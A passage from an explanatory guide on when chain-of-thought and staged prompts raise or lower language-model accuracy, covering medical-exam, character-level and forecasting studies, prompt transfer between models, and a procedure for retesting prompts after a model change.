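The position of the text mattered too. When models recited Shakespeare's sonnets before answering, accuracy generally fell as the recitation grew longer. Moving the reasoning before the solved examples, so that it no longer separated them from the answer, recovered part of the lost accuracy. This is easy to try in a staged prompt that contains examples. The paper also found that reasoning models did no better than ordinary models given plain prompts, but it tested reasoning models available in early 2025, so we can't use this result to judge current ones.

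### The paired test on medical questions

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, tested the 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, Google's medical model, on 4,183 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Compared with a plain prompt, chain of thought corrected 512 answers but made 750 correct ones wrong, lowering accuracy from 47.6% to 41.9%.

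The paired test therefore rests on 1,262 questions, enough for a normal approximation to be accurate:

z = (750 − 512) / √(750 + 512) = 238 / 35.5 ≈ 6.7

A difference of 6.7 standard deviations has a two-sided p-value of about 2 in 100 billion. The 95% interval for the loss is about 4.0 to 7.3 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

In one case, the model correctly identified organophosphate poisoning and named atropine as the antidote, but it kept reasoning and chose neostigmine, which would make the patient worse.

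Scoring may account for part of the loss. Sadanandan and Behzadan limited replies to 256 tokens and marked a reply as wrong if the program could not find an answer in it. If just under a third of the 750 spoiled answers were correct but cut off or unreadable to the program, the net loss would disappear. They do not report how many of the spoiled answers were of this kind.

The result also depends on how the plain prompt is worded. A shorter version that asked only for the answer scored 43.0%, barely more than chain of thought. When the prompts included three solved examples, chain of thought did better than the plain prompt, with 40.8% against 35.7%. So chain of thought can raise or lower accuracy on the same questions with the same model, depending on the rest of the prompt. The examples lowered accuracy both with and without chain of thought, so the best result still came from the plain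 prompt without examples.

### Character-level tasks

Models receive text as tokens, which often contain several letters. This makes it difficult for them to count letters or check for a palindrome, even though these are mechanical procedures that written steps might be expected to help with. Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on six such tasks in *SyntaxBench*, using English words and random strings.

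With four solved examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B identified palindromes correctly 95.2% of the time without thinking and 88.6% with it, a difference of about 53 of the 800 test strings. Gemma4-31B scored almost the same in both modes on tasks where its scores were already nearly perfect.

DeepSeek-R1-32B appeared to gain from thinking on several tasks, but its "non-thinking" setting did not stop it from reasoning, so the comparison is weak evidence that thinking helped. No model got more than 6.75% correct when extracting the text between two given positions in a long document. Success at checking short strings did not carry over to finding positions in long ones, even though both tasks involve keeping track of characters.

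### Forecasts and other judgements

Forecasting questions rarely have a procedure that leads to the answer. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 37 prompts against a plain request for a probability. Four models answered 100 questions about events after their training data ended, such as whether a company would declare bankruptcy. The study used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227.

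In the main analysis, no prompt gave a significant improvement. Asking first how often similar events had happened lowered the score by 0.011, as did chain of thought and step-back prompting. A simpler analysis found significant gains for step-back prompting and two prompts about frequencies, but it did not account for the models having answered the same questions.

Two prompts made the forecasts clearly worse. One asked for Bayesian reasoning and raised the score by 0.030. The other had the model propose, evaluate and select forecasts, and raised it by 0.033. Forecasts from the Bayesian prompt were also more extreme. They averaged 19.9 points from 50%, compared with 13.4 for the plain prompt. More extreme forecasts tend to worsen the score if the model has no better evidence for them. When an event does not happen, a forecast of 90% scores 0.81, and one of 70% scores 0.49.

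In a second study, the researchers combined the most promising prompts and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Asking for both past frequencies and step-by-step reasoning had an estimated effect of zero, although each had seemed slightly helpful alone. No combination gave a robust gain, even though the study reused the questions used to select the prompts. A prompt written by expert forecasters, which asked for odds under several conditions, made the results significantly worse.

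*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, a related 2026 paper, shows how unstable such results can be. It reports that a chain-of-thought prompt lowered Llama 3.1's accuracy at predicting which research idea would succeed from 30.02% to 27.38%. On a test set another team built for a similar purpose, reasoning raised the same model's accuracy from 12.80% to 36.29%. The low score without reasoning suggests that many replies contained no usable answer, so the gain may come mostly from better-formatted replies.

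A different approach is to ask the model for several estimates and average them, as one might average the guesses of a crowd. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked for five estimates with weights and compared their weighted average with a single direct estimate. The tasks covered known biases in judgement, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number. Of 45 tests planned in advance, 11 confirmed a difference in the predicted direction. Only one of these differences exceeded the minimum Jhang had defined as meaningful, and it was an increase in error.

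A follow-up experiment separated the effect of requesting weights from the effect of using them in the calculation. Requesting weights raised three measures of error by 2.75, 2.05 and 3.88 percentage points. Applying the weights to estimates the model had already written, instead of averaging them equally, changed the errors by less than 0.07 points. The added error therefore came from what the model wrote when asked for weights. This is a reason to test any first-stage list that requests weights against the same list without the request.

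Some of Jhang's problems include all the numbers needed for the answer. For example, if 10% of people have a condition, and a test detects 90% of cases but also flags 10% of healthy people, then half of those who test positive have the condition. Asking the model to work through this kind of Bayesian calculation brought its error close to the minimum. However, Bayesian reasoning hurt in forecasting, where the model had to invent the numbers.

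### What predicts a gain or a loss

The result on a new task depends on how often the first stage corrects wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. Let a be the plain prompt's accuracy, s the share of its wrong answers that the staged prompt corrects, and r the share of its right answers that it spoils. Then:

gain = s × (1 − a) − r × a

The table applies this to two of the experiments.

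| Experiment | Plain accuracy, a (%) | Wrong answers corrected, s (%) | Right answers spoiled, r (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging replies on reasoning | 81.6 | 90 | 2 | +14.9 |
| MedGemma on medical exams | 47.6 | 23 | 38 | −5.7 |

High plain accuracy makes a gain harder to achieve, because there are few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to spoil. Qwen3.6's plain accuracy on palindromes was 95.2%, so a staged prompt would have to correct wrong answers at about 20 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones just to keep accuracy the same. But plain accuracy alone is a poor predictor of the gain, since the judge improved a lot despite starting high and MedGemma got worse despite starting low.

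The other explanations concern s and r. Each of them predicts some of the results and misses others.

| Explanation | Results it predicts | Results it does not predict |
|---|---|---|
| The task needs symbolic steps | Large gains in mathematics; almost none on common sense | Losses on puzzles with hidden rules; gains on single-fact questions |
| A recallable fact is missing | Gains on StrategyQA and hard single-fact questions | Large gains in arithmetic; losses of any kind |
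| The skill resists description | Losses on artificial grammars and faces | Loss on the vehicles, where the useful rule was easy to state |
| Plain accuracy is already high | Little change on ARC-Challenge and routine chat | MedGemma's loss; the judge's gain on reasoning |

Whether a task needs symbolic steps is the best single predictor of a large gain, but only if the model can already identify which steps to take. On the puzzles with hidden rules, the model had to discover the rules, and its written attempts were often wrong. *When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for the gains. In its mathematical model, chain of thought has an advantage when every step follows the same local rule, as when adding a column of numbers.

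For factual questions, the better predictor of a gain is whether the model's answer leaves out a fact it could recall. The tests for encoding and recall can show this on a sample of questions before anyone writes a staged prompt.

None of these explanations predicted MedGemma's loss. The model changed its answer 59.1% of the time when the researchers only shuffled the options, so its answers were already unstable. Random changes lower the accuracy of any model that does better than guessing. With four options, changing a right answer always makes it wrong, but randomly changing a wrong answer makes it right only a third of the time. Extra text can therefore lower an unstable model's accuracy even when the text isn't misleading.

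### Testing a prompt on held-out tasks

1. Decide whether the claim concerns a fixed prompt or a method. For a fixed prompt, freeze the wording and allow changes only to the answer line. For a method, write down the instructions for adapting it and limit the number of development questions per task, perhaps to 20. Preferably, someone who did not invent the method should do the adapting.

2. Choose the tasks before running anything, and include some where the prompt should fail. A useful set has tasks that need calculation, tasks that depend on hard-to-recall facts, tasks that resist description and tasks the model already does well. Three collections of arithmetic problems are closer to one task than to three.

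3. Predict for each task whether accuracy will rise, fall or stay about the same, and record which explanation the prediction rests on. A prompt that helps only where its explanation predicts is easier to trust on the next task.

4. Run the plain prompt, a generic step-by-step cue, the frozen prompt and, if possible, a version rewritten for the task. Suppose that the frozen prompt gains one point on a new task and the rewritten one gains four. Three of those points then come from the rewriting, and a user who doesn't adapt the prompt should not expect them.

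5. Report the corrected and spoiled answers for every task, with a paired test that allows for the number of tasks. An average can hide a serious loss, as the programming results did.

6. Treat the task as the unit when making a claim about new tasks. A thousand questions from each of eight tasks give precise results for those eight, but they are still only eight tasks. If a prompt helps on six and hurts on two, a fair coin would split at least that unevenly 29% of the time. Eight gains out of eight would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

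If the staged prompt helps on only some tasks, it can still be useful for those. A program can send calculations to the staged prompt and other questions to the plain one, but the sorting rule needs its own test on new questions. For example, the equals sign that Sprague and colleagues used as a marker may appear only in the model's reply, after the program has already chosen a prompt.

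## Testing whether the gain carries over to other models

Staged prompts often outlast the models they were written for. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) report in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* that their company, Verint, has to move each of its customer-service products to a new model about once a year because providers retire the old ones.

As with a change of task, the test is whether the gain over the plain prompt persists. G(P, M) now stands for the gain of prompt P on model M. Comparing only the staged scores can be misleading. Suppose the old model scored 60% with the plain prompt and 71% with the staged one, and the new model scores 78% with both. The staged score has risen by seven points, but the first stage no longer improves on the plain prompt.

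### Three reasons a gain disappears

The new model may be too weak to write the first stage's text or use it. It may not store the facts, as when statements from the smallest versions of GPT-3 brought no significant gain. It may also fail to draw the right conclusion from correct facts, as the 7- to 8-billion-parameter models did in the early PREP experiments.

A stronger model may already recall the relevant facts unprompted before it answers. In that case, asking for them makes each query more expensive and brings little benefit.

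The wording may also be fitted to how the old model behaves. A developer who tries 20 versions of a prompt keeps the one that suits how that model formats lists or when it stops writing, and another model may respond differently.

Swapping the first-stage texts helps tell these cases apart. The experimenter saves the text the old model wrote for each question and has the new model answer from it.

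| Reason | New model with the plain prompt | New model with the old model's text | First-stage request rewritten for the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak to write the first stage | Low accuracy | Gain returns | No gain |
| Too weak to use the first stage | Low accuracy | No gain, even with facts that a person has checked | No gain |
| Already does the work | About as accurate as with the staged prompt | No gain | No gain |
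| Wording fitted to the old model | Any accuracy | Gain returns | Gain returns |

The last row applies only if the first-stage request is at fault. If the second-stage request is at fault, only rewriting that request will help. If a model already does the work of the stages in thinking mode, turning that mode off should bring the gain back, where the provider allows it.

### Models that are too weak

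Ma and Hewitt compared three open models with and without their reasoning text. On TriviaQA, reasoning raised recall from 45.2% to 60.1% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 41.4% to 55.1% for Olmo-3-7B. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recall rose only from 11.8% to 12.7%, and a step-by-step cue added another 0.1 points. The small model probably stores few of the facts, so intermediate text can bring out little.

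Another possible explanation is that the comparison missed part of the benefit of reasoning. Ma and Hewitt suppressed the reasoning by making the model leave its thinking section empty, but the small model still solved 65.5% of the MATH problems, slightly more than with reasoning. It was probably working them out in its visible reply, and it may have done the same with trivia questions.

In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, weaker models gained more from thinking, but all of those models were much larger than this one. The two results are consistent if models that store many facts but recall them poorly gain the most.

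### Models that already do the work

The 2025 paper *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* compared GPT-4 with leading models from 2024 on logic problems and found significant improvements only when the prompt contained no solved examples. The length of the replies suggests that GPT-4o and Claude Opus were by then reasoning in steps without being asked. The paper suggests that the providers may have added hidden instructions, but training on step-by-step solutions would have the same effect.

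*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on GSM8K with three models from 2024. Mathstral is specialised for mathematics, and the other two are general models. The last column gives each model's best score with one to 16 solved examples written by people.

| Model | Question only (%) | Step-by-step cue (%) | Human-written examples (%) |
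|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 |
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 |

The cue added 14.1 points for Llama but only 2.3 for each of the other two models. When given only the question, Llama sometimes answered before working through the problem. On a problem about mixing two drinks, it began with "16 liters", worked out the correct figure of 15, and then returned to 16. Mathstral wrote the steps first without being told to.

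The examples helped Llama but lowered Mathstral's score by almost ten points. Pushkin and colleagues attribute the loss to Mathstral having to imitate someone else's style and format. When they used Mathstral's own correct solutions as examples, it scored up to 83.6%, almost the same as with no examples, which supports this explanation.

*PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested MapCoder, a system that solves programming problems in four stages: recalling similar problems, planning, writing the program and correcting it. The table compares MapCoder's scores on the 164 HumanEval problems with those of a single prompt. "Reused" means that the prompts came from GPT-4o unchanged, and "adapted" means that a program rewrote them for the new model.

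| Model | One prompt, reused (%) | One prompt, adapted (%) | Four stages, reused (%) | Four stages, adapted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 68.70 | 79.88 | 87.59 | 87.80 |
| o3 | 92.27 | 97.15 | 94.51 | 95.73 |

The four stages added 19 points for Llama and two for o3, a stronger OpenAI model trained to reason. They scored eight points higher than the adapted single prompt for Llama, but two or three problems lower for o3. Part of Llama's gain comes from the last stage, which corrects the program using sample inputs and outputs from the problem description rather than drawing out knowledge.

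### Whether cues and training still improve recall

The step-by-step cue that Ma and Hewitt tested raised GPT-5.2's recall by amounts a user would hardly notice, from 90.8% to 91.5% on TriviaQA and from 57.0% to 58.1% on Natural Questions.

Training improved recall much more than the cue did. Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA questions, using reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer and its format. Recall on the test questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%, while the cue had added 1.1 points. Training the model to imitate its own successful reasoning raised recall to 63.8%. Some of the improvement on TriviaQA may come from facts that appeared in both training and test questions, so results on other datasets are more reliable. Recall rose by 4.2 points on Natural Questions and 2.1 on HotpotQA, but the 0.6-point rise on SimpleQA was not statistically significant.

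The trained model's reasoning was only slightly longer, averaging 107 tokens on TriviaQA compared with 94 for the untrained model, and it often reached the answer sooner. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the untrained model considered Rabindranath Tagore and settled on an "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model named Rudyard Kipling right away.

After training, the cue still improved recall a little, by 0.6 points on TriviaQA and 1.6 on Natural Questions. But the share of answers that exactly matched the reference fell by 1.5 and 3.1 points, respectively. With the cue, the model more often put other words around the right answer, which would be a problem for a program that needs only the answer.

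### Prompts fitted to one model

In *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of prompt transfer. They studied AutoPrompt, which searches for the five tokens that best make a particular model fill in a fact. They tested the resulting prompts, which no person would write, on 15 models and about 25,000 facts.

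Prompts found for BERT-base scored 50.09% on that model but averaged 26.87% over all 15 models, about the same as always giving the most common answer for each type of fact (26.91%). That drop overstates the loss from reusing prompts, because many of the other models scored poorly with any prompt. With prompts found for each model, the average was 32.62%, about six points higher than with BERT-base's prompts. BERT-base's prompts worked well on the closely related BERT-large, which scored 47.01% with them and 49.52% with its own.

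Rakotonirina and colleagues halved the loss by having BERT-base propose candidate prompts and T5-large choose among them, which raised the average to 29.48%. The choice of models mattered a great deal, and another pair averaged only 15.98%.

Newer studies use readable prompts and automatic optimisers, which repeatedly rewrite a prompt and keep the versions that score best. Wang and colleagues define the transfer gap as

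gap = A(new model, old model's best prompt) − A(new model, new model's best prompt)

where A is accuracy. On HumanEval, GPT-5's best prompt scored 68.70% on Llama-3.1-70B, whose own best prompt scored 79.47%, a gap of about 11 points. In the other direction, the gap was 2.4 points. But Llama also scored 68.7% with the default prompt. Moving GPT-5's prompt to Llama therefore gave up an improvement that Llama could have had, without making it worse than before. The transfer gap and G(P, M) answer different questions, and a prompt can have a large gap while still beating the plain prompt.

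PromptBridge, their method for closing the gap, starts with 54 programming tasks. An optimiser finds the best prompt for each task, separately for the old and the new model. GPT-5 then summarises how the two sets of prompts differ and uses that summary to rewrite the prompt for a new task. The table gives averages over five programming benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the old model.

| New model | GPT-4o's prompt reused (%) | Adapted by PromptBridge (%) | Optimised on the new task itself (%) |
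|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 63.5 | 69.0 | 69.8 |
| o4-mini | 65.1 | 70.7 | 68.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37.2 | 42.6 | – |

For o3, adaptation recovered almost 90% of the performance gap between the reused and optimised prompts. For o4-mini, it did better than direct optimisation, so the optimiser had evidently not found the best prompt. The reused prompt was a general one, not closely tuned to GPT-4o, so the table mainly measures how much tuning for the new model can add, rather than how much a well-tuned prompt loses when it is used on another model.

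Rewriting a prompt can also make it worse. When Wang and colleagues simply told GPT-5 the name of the new model and asked for a better prompt, o3's score on CodeContests, a set of competition problems, fell from 48.61% to 31.88%. Another optimiser cut Llama's HumanEval score from 68.70% to 35.98%.

Several other studies found smaller losses, or none on average:

- *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) moved prompts for chess puzzles between models. Accuracy rose in 31 of 49 pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. A prompt from a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.49% to 17.59%.
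- *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports an average change of −1.4% on 400 questions about whether one text follows from another. About 90% of the individual answers stayed the same.
- *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) optimised prompts on DeepSeek-V3. They usually helped Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1 too, but by less, and in a few cases they did worse than the original prompt.
- *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened solved examples as far as each of six models allowed. Most of the shortened prompts worked on other models, but one from Qwen-2.5-32B failed on all five.

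These averages hide large differences between pairs of models. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites earlier research in which the best prompt templates did not carry over even between models in the same family. None of these experiments tested whether prompts asking for facts or distinguishing descriptions carry over between models, so they are only indirect evidence about such prompts.

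### A case from a working product

Verint's product answers questions from supplied documents and handles about 5.3 million conversations a month. Casey and colleagues took its prompt, which was written for Claude 3 Haiku, and tried it almost unchanged on other models. Seven of the ten configurations they compared in full gave more correct answers than Claude 3 Haiku on both test sets.

Casey and colleagues then tried to adapt the prompt to Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, by hand and with two automatic tools, but no version was clearly better than the original. One tool's prompts raised correctness by 7 to 8 points on Verint's own questions, partly because the model declined to answer more often, but not on HotpotQA. They concluded that the original prompt generalised "surprisingly well". The test sets were small. The product also takes its facts from documents, so a prompt that depends on the model's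 recall might not carry over as easily.

The failures they did find concerned format. The product needs replies in XML, a structured text format, and two open models from OpenAI could not produce it consistently. Qwen3-32B had similar trouble until the team added examples of correct output. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* also reports, on a much larger scale, that instructions about meaning transfer reliably while output formats need adapting. In a staged prompt, the request for relevant facts is therefore likely to transfer to another model better than the answer line or the layout of the list.

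### What OpenAI and Anthropic advise

In 2022, OpenAI recommended adding "Let's think step by step" to difficult questions, in a guide it has since archived. Its *Prompt engineering* now distinguishes reasoning models, which produce their own chain of thought, from GPT models, which benefit from more explicit instructions. The *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises developers to describe the result they want and not to carry over every old instruction, because older prompts often specify the process in too much detail. *Using GPT-6.2* contains no step-by-step cue. Developers choose how much the model thinks with a setting called reasoning effort.

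Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* gives similar advice for Claude. A general instruction such as "think thoroughly" often works better than a plan written by a person, and asking for a chain of thought is a fallback for when thinking is off. On several recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, a request to write out the reasoning may be declined. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that instructions written for earlier models can lower output quality, and suggests removing them if the model does better without them.

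Anthropic still recommends separate requests when a developer needs to inspect the intermediate text or enforce an order of steps. For long documents, it also recommends having the model quote the relevant passages before doing the task. Quoting resembles a first stage that asks for facts, except that the facts come from the document.

Much of this agrees with the measurements. Mathstral did worse with human-written solutions, and o3 gained little from MapCoder's four stages. Factual recall is a partial exception, since a cue still gave GPT-5.2 a small gain. Ma and Hewitt ran that test at medium reasoning effort, and a higher setting might have produced the same gain without the cue.

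Anthropic describes a few well-chosen examples in a prompt as a reliable way to improve accuracy and consistency, but Pushkin and colleagues found that examples lowered accuracy for two of three models. They chose the examples at random and tested small, older models, so their result doesn't refute the advice for Claude. However, Anthropic's guides include no measurements to support the advice, and Anthropic tells developers to check model-specific techniques with their own tests.

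Some of the tests are also harder to run on the newest models. Thinking is always on in Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and OpenAI tells developers who had turned reasoning off to use the "low" setting with GPT-6.2, so a plain prompt on these models may still produce hidden intermediate text. GPT-6.2 does not accept a temperature setting or return token probabilities, which rules out Liu and colleagues' way of choosing an answer. Claude models from version 4.6 on no longer let the user write the beginning of the reply, so the first-token test for stored facts won't work on them.

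### Retesting after a change of model

1. Before the old model disappears, run both prompts on a fixed set of questions. Save every answer and every first-stage text, since nobody can reproduce them once the provider has withdrawn the model.

2. Run the plain prompt on the new model, at the lowest thinking setting and at the one intended for use. Read a sample of the wrong replies and repair the answer line if necessary.

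3. Run the old staged prompt unchanged. Compare it with the new model's plain prompt in a paired test, and count refusals and unreadable replies separately from wrong answers.

4. Remove one part of the staged prompt at a time and run the rest.

5. Keep a part only if it earns its cost:

gain in accuracy × cost of a wrong answer > added cost per question

6. Run the reduced prompt on new questions. Parts can overlap, so two that each seem unnecessary may not be safe to remove together.

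Suppose we prompt a model in stages to list facts, clean up the list, and then answer the question twice, once with the options in each order. The table gives invented results for 4,000 questions.

| Version | Requests | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1 | 78.0 |
| Full staged prompt | 4 | 81.0 |
| Without cleaning up the list | 3 | 80.9 |
| Without the second order | 3 | 80.2 |
| Without the facts, and so without the clean-up | 2 | 78.6 |

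If each request costs 0.2 cents and a wrong answer costs 10 cents to fix, a request must add at least two points to pay for itself. The clean-up adds 0.1 points and the second order 0.8, so both should be dropped. Asking for the facts adds 2.3 points, from 78.6% to 80.9%, which is just enough. The resulting prompt, with one request for facts and one for the answer, is not in the table and still needs its own test. Its advantage is so close to the two-point threshold that even 4,000 questions leave the decision uncertain, so the simpler prompt is the better choice.

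If the staged prompt no longer helps, the exchange of first-stage texts can show whether the prompt is worth rewriting. Gains measured on the questions used to guide the rewriting will be too high. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), gains on test questions averaged about 61% of those on the questions used to guide the optimiser, and accuracy on the test questions fell in four runs.

Average accuracy can also hide answers that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured how often this happened when models judged search results with the same prompt. The rate was 22.6% for the change from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.0, but 2.3% from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash. With a different prompt, the rates were much higher for nearly all the model families.

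One remedy is to keep sending the riskiest questions to the old model, but those are hard to identify. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports a test of sending 10% of questions back to the old model. The new model's low confidence identified 40% of the newly wrong answers in one update and none in another. Only one of the three updates reported in detail showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points.

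The stages of a prompt can be moved to a new model one at a time. Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Llama in a single stage of MapCoder and left the other stages unchanged. The score fell from 92.68% to 92.07%, a difference of one problem, when Llama did the planning, and to 88.41% when it corrected the program. A cheaper model could probably have done the planning, but the corrections still needed the stronger one.
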